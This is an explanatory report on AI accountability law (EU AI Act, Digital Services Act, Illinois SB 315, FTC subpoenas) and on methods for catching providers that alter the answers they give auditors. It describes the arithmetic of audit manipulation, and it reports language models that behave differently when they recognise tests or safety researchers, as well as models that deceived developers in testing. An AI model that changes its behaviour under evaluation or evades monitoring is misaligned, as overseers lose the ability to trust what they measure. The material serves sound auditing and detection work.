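If a high-risk system causes a serious incident, the provider has to report it under Article 73, normally within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination by a lending model could qualify even if no one is physically injured.

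These reports go to market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that police products already on sale. For banks, these are usually the financial supervisors. Article 74, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces online, gives them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, if necessary through a remote connection. To get the source code, they must make a reasoned request and need the code to assess whether the system complies. They must also have first exhausted the tests and audits they can do with the data and documents, or found them insufficient.

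This order protects trade secrets, but it suits older software better than modern AI. A neural network's source code mostly describes how to train and run it, while what it has learned is stored in its weights, which Article 74 does not mention. An authority could still learn a lot from the training data and test applications.

Other public bodies can also obtain the lender's documentation. Under Article 77, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an equality body that needs the documentation to investigate discrimination can ask the market surveillance authority for it, in accessible language and a machine-readable format. The authority must get it from the lender if necessary. The applicant cannot demand the documentation, though a separate article gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions.

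### Providers that assess themselves

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must go through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, the provider does this assessment alone for most of the uses listed in Annex III, including credit.

Under the procedure in Annex VI, the lender first verifies that its own quality management system complies with the Act. It then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the model meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider has to read the documentation unless an authority later asks to see it.

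Of the systems listed in Annex III, outside assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, currently assess only the biometric ones, as a recital to the 2026 amendment confirms. Even a biometric provider can choose to assess its own system if it has applied official technical standards. The rules for AI inside products mostly follow existing product law, so a manufacturer whose medical device already needs an outside assessor will have one for the AI as well.

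Review by a notified body is much stricter than self-assessment. A notified body has full access to the datasets, can require more tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can ask for the trained model and its parameters. The Act's recitals justify the narrow use of notified bodies in an initial phase on the grounds that professional certifiers had limited experience outside product safety. That was a reasonable concern in 2024, since a rushed inspection by people who don't understand a credit model might be worth little. But a bank that buys credit software with a declaration of conformity could easily assume that somebody independent had checked it, when the provider had assessed it itself.

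### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

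Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, either because the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office can appoint outside experts and request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to cover white-box access. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

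The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office similar powers over finished systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot, and over those inside the largest online platforms. Under the new Article 75a, officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, seal rooms and question staff. They can also order a company to give access to its systems, explain them, and retain data and documents, and they can appoint independent auditors. The AI Office can impose penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company delays submitting to an inspection or answering a formal request.

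The power to order explanations is the closest the Act comes to requiring explainability for regulators. Article 75a doesn't define an adequate explanation. Under Article 75c, a company can be fined for giving incomplete information as well as false information, which should discourage it from leaving material facts out of a true account.

### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

Much of this is not yet binding. Legislators postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which define the category and set out the documentation and logging requirements and the duties of providers. According to the amendment's recitals, they did so because technical standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly.

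| Duty or power | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Documentation and logs for Annex III uses, including credit (Articles 11 and 12) | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| Documentation and logs for AI in regulated products (Articles 11 and 12) | Starts 2 August 2028 |
| National authorities' access to documents, data and source code (Article 74) | Applies since 2 August 2026, but has little to cover until the high-risk category takes effect |
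| Documentation of general-purpose models | Applies since 2 August 2025; models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 |
| Commission requests and evaluations (Articles 91 and 92) | Apply since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Office inspections and orders for access and explanations (Article 75a) | Apply since 2 August 2026 |

The reasoning for Article 74 also applies to incident reports and conformity assessments for high-risk systems. Legislators left the articles on both formally in place, but a company can hardly assess a system against requirements that don't yet apply. National Law Review (2026) warns companies against reading the amendment as a general pause, and ComplexDiscovery (2026) makes a similar point about the AI Office, whose full enforcement role kept its August start date. So in December 2026, the Commission can demand the documentation for a leading chatbot's model, while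 the lender's regulator has to rely on other law, such as banking or data-protection rules.

The lender may be exempt for longer than the table shows. Under Article 111, systems already in use before the new date are subject to the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after it. A lender that installs its model in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could run it for years without writing the Annex IV documentation. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The exemption has no end date for private lenders, which gives them a reason to keep an old model.

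### Explanations and audits of the largest platforms

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to provide explanations and undergo outside audits.

Under Article 40(3), the Commission or the national coordinator in the company's home country can ask such a company to explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithmic systems, including those that recommend content. If this law had existed in 2018, officials could have asked Facebook how heavily its News Feed weighted each signal, learned of the extra weight on emoji reactions, and then asked what testing it was based on.

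They would have had to think of asking. Facebook had not yet noticed the problem, so it might well have first described the weighting as a harmless way to measure interest. When asked for an explanation, a company can explain its system only as well as it understands it, and regulators need enough expertise to ask follow-up questions.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers how the company meets its main duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society. The auditors can enter premises, obtain all relevant data and put oral or written questions to the company. They give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is simply positive, they add recommendations, and the company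 has a month to adopt a report that explains how it will follow them or why it won't.

The company chooses its auditor, so the law limits their relationship. Auditors can't have sold the company other services connected with the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to in the 12 months after it. They can't audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years or charge a fee that depends on the result. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who hopes the company will hire them again next year still has a reason to judge it favorably.

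### Yearly audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of leading AI developers, under Senate Bill 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In the text that the Senate passed, the audits apply to "large frontier developers", defined as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, counting affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The lender would fall far short of these thresholds, which do not depend on how well a model performs.

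The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds, secures unreleased models and handles risks from using its models internally. Before releasing a new model, the company must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments.

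A company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the audit's result.

The auditor checks only whether the company complied with the section of the law on frameworks and reports, although the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes these as audits of AI models. A company could pass by faithfully following an undemanding framework it wrote itself, much like the developer in the earlier example, which claims only to have thought about safety. The ten compulsory subjects make an empty framework harder to write, but the company still sets its own thresholds.

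The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law. This is outside-the-box access, and the text does not mention querying the model or accessing its weights, so an auditor who wanted to do either would have to argue that it counted as necessary material. The company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These rules protect secrets that would be dangerous if stolen, but they make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work later.

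The audit report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviation, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. The company keeps the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

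Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why. Oddly, state officials who ask for the report also get a redacted copy. Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, but the audit section gives officials no clear right to do so. A regulator that can't read the whole report has to trust the company's judgment about what to remove.

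The auditors also have little guidance. The text requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which are well established for financial accounts but not for AI safety. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), the only generally recognised framework for AI risk is a voluntary one from NIST, the US standards institute. California and Virginia took steps towards standards, registration or licensing for auditors in 2026.

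### California and New York

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law follow the same regulatory template, with nearly identical definitions and thresholds since New York amended its act. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and report on new models before release. Neither California nor New York requires a yearly outside audit.

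California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the first parts of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains that Illinois also has a 72-hour limit, which falls to 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

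The Illinois text defines an incident more narrowly than the word suggests. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Many of the near misses that regulators would learn most from could therefore go unreported.

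The fines are small for companies of this size. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can sue. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The audit may influence companies more through embarrassment than through fines, since investors and customers would see a published finding that a company ignored its own safety framework.

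### Demands that the company does not control

In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena that lets it gather evidence before any lawsuit. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, which are part of an investigation that began that summer. They followed a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in testing.

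*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a source who said each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials matter because the FTC's authority here comes from consumer law, under which it can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company advertised a safeguard while its incident files showed that the safeguard was failing, the FTC could use the two sets of documents together as evidence of deception.

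On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. OpenAI said it would cooperate constructively, and Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

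The Illinois law will require an audit every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The company knows the criteria in advance, picks the auditor and has to publish the auditor's conclusion. With a subpoena, the FTC picks the questions, and its staff can investigate areas that no auditor was hired to examine. The company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand, but if it refuses to comply, the FTC can go to court to enforce the subpoena. Executives who lie under oath risk prosecution.

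These powers make subpoenas better for uncovering concealment, which auditors at the lower assurance levels had to assume wasn't happening. But a subpoena usually comes after something has gone wrong. The public learns nothing from it about companies the agency hasn't investigated, and the agency may keep what it learns confidential for years or settle without publishing it. A subpoena also produces many documents without an expert's opinion on what they mean, and it can't recover logs that a company lawfully deleted months earlier. The FTC therefore benefits from any law that makes companies keep good records, even one it doesn't enforce.

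### Whether paperwork shows what a system does

Critics of documentation duties object that a company's records don't show what its system does. The lender could produce 300 pages on fairness for a model that discriminates, and the length of the file might reassure a busy regulator. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) similarly contrasts laws that rely on developers' own documents with the independent verification that Illinois has added.

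The objection is largely right about self-assessment, where the same company builds the system, describes it and approves the description. It also applies in part to the Illinois audits. An independent auditor who reads only the company's materials can catch contradictions between them, but may miss an error that is repeated in all of them.

Records can answer questions about a company's conduct that experiments on the model cannot. If a regulator wants to know whether managers saw evidence of discrimination before they released the model, a signed test report dated before the release is direct evidence. Records also differ in how easy they are to fake. A manager can write a reassuring design memo in an afternoon, possibly after the regulator has called. Inventing two million log entries that agree with customers' letters, bank transfers and complaints would be a much larger fraud and would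 involve more people who might talk.

Records are most useful to an auditor who can also run the system. Suppose a lender records in its change history that it removed postcodes from its model in March. The auditor can submit two applications that differ only in postcode. The model should give the same answer to the same application, so if it approves one and refuses the other, either the record is false or something else in the lender's process still uses postcodes. The record gives the auditor a reason to try that pair out of millions of possible ones, and the test lets the auditor check the record instead of taking the lender's word. The auditor can also check recorded test results by repeating a sample of the tests with the lender's own data.

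Written statements also carry penalties that a model's outputs don't. Companies can face fines under the AI Act for giving authorities false or incomplete information, and the Illinois law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a lender tells the regulator in writing that "the model does not use postcodes", an auditor's test can prove the claim wrong, but only if the auditor queries the same model that decides real applications.

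## How auditors detect answers altered for the audit

A provider usually knows when an audit is under way. The regulator announces it, the two sides agree how the auditor will connect to the system, and the auditor's queries arrive together. A dishonest lender could therefore use one model for its customers and send the auditor fairer answers. The auditor would measure the parity gap in those answers correctly, but the result would not describe the model used for customers.

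Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, call it audit manipulation when a company changes its answers to the regulator but not to anyone else. They mention a study of Facebook's recommendations whose critics found that the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the research. Such a change may be innocent, but the researchers can't tell from their own data whether it is.

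### Meta's Ad Library and the Japanese regulators

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a public database, the Ad Library, where anyone can search the ads on its platforms by keyword. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams, such as fake celebrity endorsements made with AI, and Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Reuters obtained internal documents about what Meta did next, and its investigation appears in Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). In the documents, Meta's staff estimated that verifying advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking the unverified ones could cost up to 4.8% of revenue.

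Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scam ads. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They wrote that they wanted to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and on the last four days they found none. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta later built keyword lists for other countries.

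Meta spokesperson Andy Stone denied that this was misleading. He said the company had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called Meta's approach "regulatory theater" (Carrier Management, 2025).

Stone has a point, since Meta really did delete the ads, and a lender that lied about its decisions would be doing something worse. But the regulators treated their searches as a sample of all the ads on the platform. Once Meta had specially cleaned that sample, they could learn little from it about the other ads. They could have checked by also searching with words they had never used before. If scams were common in those results but absent from the usual ones, Meta had mostly cleaned up the usual results rather than the platform as a whole.

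### How few answers need to change

Meta had to delete a lot of ads, but altering a fairness audit can take much less work. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how much less. If p₁ and p₀ are the approval rates of groups 1 and 0, the demographic parity gap is

d = p₁ − p₀,

and the lender passes if |d| ≤ ε, where ε is the limit. One changed answer among a group's 200 applications moves its approval rate by 1/200, so a change has the largest effect in the smaller group. If that group has n_min applications, a lender that is over the limit must change at least

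m = (|d| − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up, to pass.

Suppose the auditor sends 400 applications, 200 from each group, and the approval rates may differ by at most five percentage points. The model approves 128 applications from group A (64%) and 116 from group B (58%), so the gap is six points. The lender has to hide one point, which is two of group B's 200 applications. If it reports two of group B's refusals as approvals, that group's rate rises to 118/200, or 59%, and the lender passes.

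If only 40 of the 400 applications came from group B, one changed answer would move that group's rate by 2.5 percentage points. Godinot and colleagues therefore advise auditors to avoid sampling groups of very unequal size, even when the groups are unequal in the population.

### Planted queries

An auditor can catch altered answers by including some queries to which it already knows the true answers. Godinot and colleagues call these queries canaries. For the lender, the true answer is the one an ordinary customer gets, so the auditor could use the applications of 20 volunteers who have kept their decision letters. If the lender refused a volunteer in March and tells the auditor in April that its model approves the same application, the lender would need to explain the difference.

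Let m be the number of answers the provider has changed, out of n. Let k be the number of planted queries, and q the chance that the provider can't distinguish a planted query from the others. Each planted query then has a chance of qm/n of being among the changed answers. The chance that at least one of them is, which exposes the provider, is

P = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

If 20 of 400 queries were planted and perfectly disguised (q = 1), the auditor would have only about a 10% chance of detecting a provider that changed two answers, because 1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.10. If the provider changed 40 answers, the chance would be about 88%, but it would fall to 64% if the provider could recognise half of the planted queries.

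Planted queries are therefore good at catching large alterations but often miss small ones, which are enough to bring a lender just over the limit back under it. To have a 95% chance of catching a lender that changed two answers, the auditor would need to know the true answers to about 310 of the 400 queries, and could then nearly measure the gap without the lender's help.

Disguising the test matters even more for language models, because test questions often look odd. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) deals with companies that sell access to a published model but may secretly run a cheaper one. Such a company could spot unusual questions and send only those to the published model, so the paper's test uses questions like those of ordinary users and asks each one once. The auditor also runs a copy of the published model and ranks each of the company's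 answers among the copy's answers to the same question. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. The auditor can make this comparison because anyone can download the published model, whereas the lender's regulator has no copy of the lender's model.

A mismatch doesn't prove deceit, however. The lender may have retrained its model since March. If the auditor got the "true" answers by asking a panel of people what the decision should be, one option Godinot and colleagues suggest, the model's mistakes will cause some mismatches even if the lender hasn't altered any answers.

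Answers can differ even between one company's products. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the public chat pages and through the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers and many testers use. They switched off personalisation and sent the two copies of each prompt within seconds of each other. Across nine benchmarks, the API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between two successive versions of the model.

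Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat pages' behaviour by adjusting the API's settings and adding the hidden instructions that chat products are thought to use, but this didn't reliably remove the difference. They couldn't confirm that the API and the chat page used the same version of a model, and they don't accuse anyone of cheating. Still, a regulator who tests a chatbot through its API may be testing something slightly better than what the public gets.

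An auditor needs to know how often unaltered answers to the same query differ before treating a mismatch as suspicious. If a chatbot's unaltered answers differ 2% of the time, 20 planted queries will produce at least one false alarm in about a third of audits. A typical credit model always gives the same answer to the same application, so even one unexplained mismatch is worth pursuing.

### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

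It is expensive to collect true answers, so auditors can't simply plant more queries. Godinot and colleagues instead try to make the provider change more answers to get the same benefit. In their protocol, R²esPIR, the provider answers many more queries than the auditor will read, and doesn't find out which ones count. For the lender, it would work like this:

1. The lender and the auditor agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 applications. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for changes until it resembles the lender's real applicants.
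2. The lender runs its model on all 2,000 and puts the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code computed from the table. The auditor can't read the answers from the digest but can use it to detect any later change to the table.
3. The auditor picks 400 applications at random, adds a few planted queries, and fetches the answers by private information retrieval, a way of looking something up in a database without its owner learning what.
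4. The auditor calculates the gap from the 400 answers and compares the planted ones with their true answers.

In the third step, the auditor retrieves an answer from the lender's table without revealing which one. Suppose the table has four answers, (1, 0, 1, 1), and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes the request as (0, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, which is the third answer. The auditor encrypts the request before sending it, using a scheme that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The lender can then do this calculation without seeing where the 1 is, and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can read. The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of the same size, so the lender's trade secrets are no more exposed.

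Suppose the gap is six points across the 2,000 candidates, half of them from each group. The lender could reduce the gap in the whole table to five points with ten changes, but the auditor's random sample of 400 could easily show a larger gap, so the lender would pass only about half the time. Removing the gap completely would take 60 changes, or 3% of the table, compared with 0.5% of the answers in the ordinary audit. With that many changes, 20 planted queries would expose the lender about 46% of the time instead of 10%.

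Even with no gap in the table, the lender would fail about one audit in four because of sampling chance, as would an honest lender with no gap. This is a good reason to read more than 400 answers.

The protocol is less effective against a lender willing to risk failing the audit. Ten changes in 2,000 are the same share as two in 400, so planted queries are no more likely to catch them. A larger table raises the chance of detection only if the lender wants to pass reliably and so changes more answers than it strictly needs to. The paper's main theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with a chosen probability, but it doesn't show that a provider who made fewer would fail.

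Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models they had trained on three public datasets, covering credit-card defaults, criminal reoffending and hate speech. They assumed that the provider wanted to hide half of its gap and, under the new protocol, aimed for an 80% chance of passing. The auditor read the same number of answers in both kinds of audit. These are four of their seven settings, with 50 planted queries:

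| Data and groups compared | True gap | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, hidden selection | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, hidden selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default, gender | 2.8 points | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Reoffending, gender | 14.8 points | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Reoffending, race | 16.4 points | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
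| Hate speech, language | 0.8 points | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The chance of detection often nearly doubles because the calculation assumes that the provider removes its whole gap, whereas in an ordinary audit it would remove only half. For reoffending and race, the gap of 0.164 multiplied by the 947 people in the smaller group of the candidate set is about 155, almost exactly the number of changes in the table. The provider also removes its whole gap in the other settings. The results depend on this assumption, and nobody tried to fool an auditor.

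The hate-speech result is less bad than it looks, because a provider with a gap of less than one point has little to hide. The credit-card result is more worrying, because even with 50 planted queries, an auditor would fail to catch the provider almost two times in three.

The retrieval itself takes little time and data. The exchange took about a thousandth of a second with a 128-kilobyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers. With an 8-gigabyte table, it took 3.6 seconds and transferred about 2.4 megabytes of data. These figures exclude the preparation, in which the provider runs its model on every candidate and computes the digest. That would be quick for a credit model, but could take a lot of computation for a large language model that has to write a long answer to each of a million prompts.

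The provider also knows the candidate set, so it could still answer all 2,000 applications with a more lenient model than the one it uses for customers. Hiding the selection would not prevent this, so the auditor would have to rely on the planted queries. Godinot and colleagues would prefer to let auditors run secret inputs through an encrypted model, without a shared list, but they consider this too slow for now.

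### Using knowledge the provider lacks

Auditors can also check whether the provider's answers are accurate enough to be believable. In the method of Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the auditor privately collects cases with known outcomes, such as past borrowers whose repayment history the auditor got from a source other than the lender. A competent credit model should approve most of those who repaid and refuse most of those who didn't. The auditor sets a maximum error rate, above which the answers are too inaccurate to plausibly come from a model that a company would use. The lender has to stay below that rate and also meet the parity limit. A lender that has changed many answers to look fair may have made them too inaccurate to pass.

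Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the auditor's data must stay secret. A provider that knew the data and the maximum error rate could always find answers that passed both the fairness and accuracy tests, as long as some fair model could be accurate enough. Auditors therefore can't rely on well-known public datasets to detect altered answers.

The method also fails if the auditor's data shows no gap between the groups. If both groups repaid equally often in the auditor's records, an unfair lender that evens out its approvals for the audit brings its answers closer to those records, so the auditor cannot detect the change.

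In experiments, the researchers predicted employment from 2018 US census data for Minnesota, and traits such as smiling from photographs of celebrities. They simulated a provider that applied established methods for repairing unfair models only to the answers it gave the auditor. This provider could hide a gap of 10 to 20 points. When the researchers increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000, the gap that the provider could hide fell towards zero for smiling. In the other cases, the provider could still hide some of the gap even with 5,000 queries.

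Smiling is easy to recognise, so good models rarely give different answers about it and the auditor can insist on a very low error rate. On harder tasks, even unaltered models make many mistakes, and altered answers are hard to tell apart from those mistakes. Lending is surely one of the harder tasks, since nobody can predict very accurately who will repay. The method would protect the lender's regulator from crude manipulation but probably not from a gap of a few points. However, the experiments assumed the worst case for the auditor, in which the provider saw all the queries before answering any.

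### What inside access adds

Auditors have a better chance of detecting altered answers when they can see more than the final answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes an experiment with 1,500 small classifiers, in which the simulated provider sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different query. The researchers trained a detector to identify these swapped responses. Its score was the probability that it would rate a swapped response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5.

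With only yes-or-no answers, the detector scored about 0.5, however many queries it had. The detector's score rose by 0.08 on average when it also had access to the model's raw numerical score, by another 0.06 with the layer of the network nearest the output, and by another 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. These classifiers had only five input features, so the exact figures may not apply to larger systems. The general pattern makes sense because faking a whole series of internal calculations is harder than changing a yes to a no.

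The same researchers found that inside access made little difference when the detector had to estimate a fairness gap, while more queries helped much more. An auditor might therefore need only the lender's answers to calculate the gap, but need access to the inside of the model to check whether those answers are genuine. This weakens the argument that black-box access is enough for discrimination audits, at least when the company has a motive to cheat.

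Sometimes the auditor and the customers get the same model, so comparing their answers reveals nothing. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers companies that edit a trained model's parameters by hand, and companies that train many models and keep the one whose figures suit them. Queries alone wouldn't expose the edits, but an auditor with both the training data and the code would find them. Cherry-picking is harder to catch, because the chosen model did come from that data and code, and repeating the training would confirm it. The paper suggests that companies register their plan for choosing a model in advance, so that auditors can check whether they followed it.

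These methods also assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a platform that colludes with an auditor. A zero-knowledge proof wouldn't solve this, because it can show that a calculation was correct without showing that the auditor put in the model's real answers. The paper's system compares each auditor's new reports with that auditor's earlier ones, not with other auditors' reports, so it doesn't penalise an honest auditor whose results differ from the rest.

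### Models that respond to who is asking

A language model can respond differently to auditors without any instruction from its provider. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the outside testing organisation Apollo Research found low rates of deception. But Apollo could not rule out that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests (Fortune, 2025).

In August 2026, the nonprofit AI lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues test whether models also respond to the identity of the user. This matters in practice because some AI tools automatically give the model the user's email address. The researchers made up 280 user profiles in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They gave Claude the same tasks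 under each profile, with about 100 items per task. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade other answers, and respond to requests that might be harmful.

The average differences were small. With well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problems. The grades it gave were 0.11 points lower out of ten. In the ethical dilemmas, it reasoned before answering 4 percentage points more often. On average, it refused borderline requests equally often.

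The effects were much larger for a few individuals, mostly safety researchers. For one of them, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests with suspicion. In a comparison between that person and ordinary users on 24 models from six families, confidence fell in 22, and the fall was statistically significant in 16.

An auditor would rarely detect altered answers by reading the model's written reasoning. In the main experiment, Claude mentioned the user's identity in 0.84% of cases and the possibility of a test in 1.5%. Some older models mentioned the user far more often, in one case 64% of the time. The latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3% of the time, although their behaviour still shifted.

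Zhong and colleagues describe the shifts as fairly benign. They mostly measured the models' opinions and manner, not performance on critical tasks, and in pilot experiments they found no effect on some tasks with more objective answers. An auditor may therefore have little to worry about when asking a model for facts, but more when asking it to assess its own honesty. The study also suggests a simple precaution, which is to send the same questions from several accounts, including some with no link to an auditor or an AI company, and compare the answers.

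### Sampling real use

A more thorough precaution is to study what the system does for its real users. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors can't rely on testing environments alone and must find a way to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote its study, objects that samples of past use don't help anyone anticipate new problems.

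Examining real use also helps because test writers are poor at imagining what people will say. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested 23 text and speech models on what they disclose about their identity. It found that people's questions were far more diverse than machine-generated ones, and that only 31% of people asked about identity directly when the situation was ambiguous. The wording and context of a question affected the answer more than the choice of model did, so an auditor who tested only direct questions could badly misjudge how the models behave in practice.

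But Steinhardt's objection is decisive for some risks. A regulator who wants to know whether a model would help someone build a weapon can't wait for a customer to try. Sampling can miss rare failures, just as testing can. Real cases also seldom come in pairs that differ only in postcode, so the auditor would still have to make those up. Sampling private conversations raises problems of consent as well, and the company usually controls the logs the auditor would sample.

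For the lender, an auditor can combine the two approaches by resubmitting real applications from the log during the audit. The logged applications then serve as planted queries, and there could be thousands of them instead of 20. The lender could falsify the log to match its altered answers, so the auditor would also write to a random sample of applicants and ask what the lender had told them.

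## Explaining a single decision and checking the explanation

An auditor who catches every altered answer can determine how the lender treats groups of people. But the refused applicant wants to know about the decision in her own case. In the EU she has a legal right to ask for the reason, but she will find it much harder to check whether the lender's answer is true.

### The right to an explanation

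Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in important decisions that a company makes about them by purely automated means. The regulation's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

For years nobody knew how much information was enough. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had run an automated assessment and rated her a bad risk. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good.

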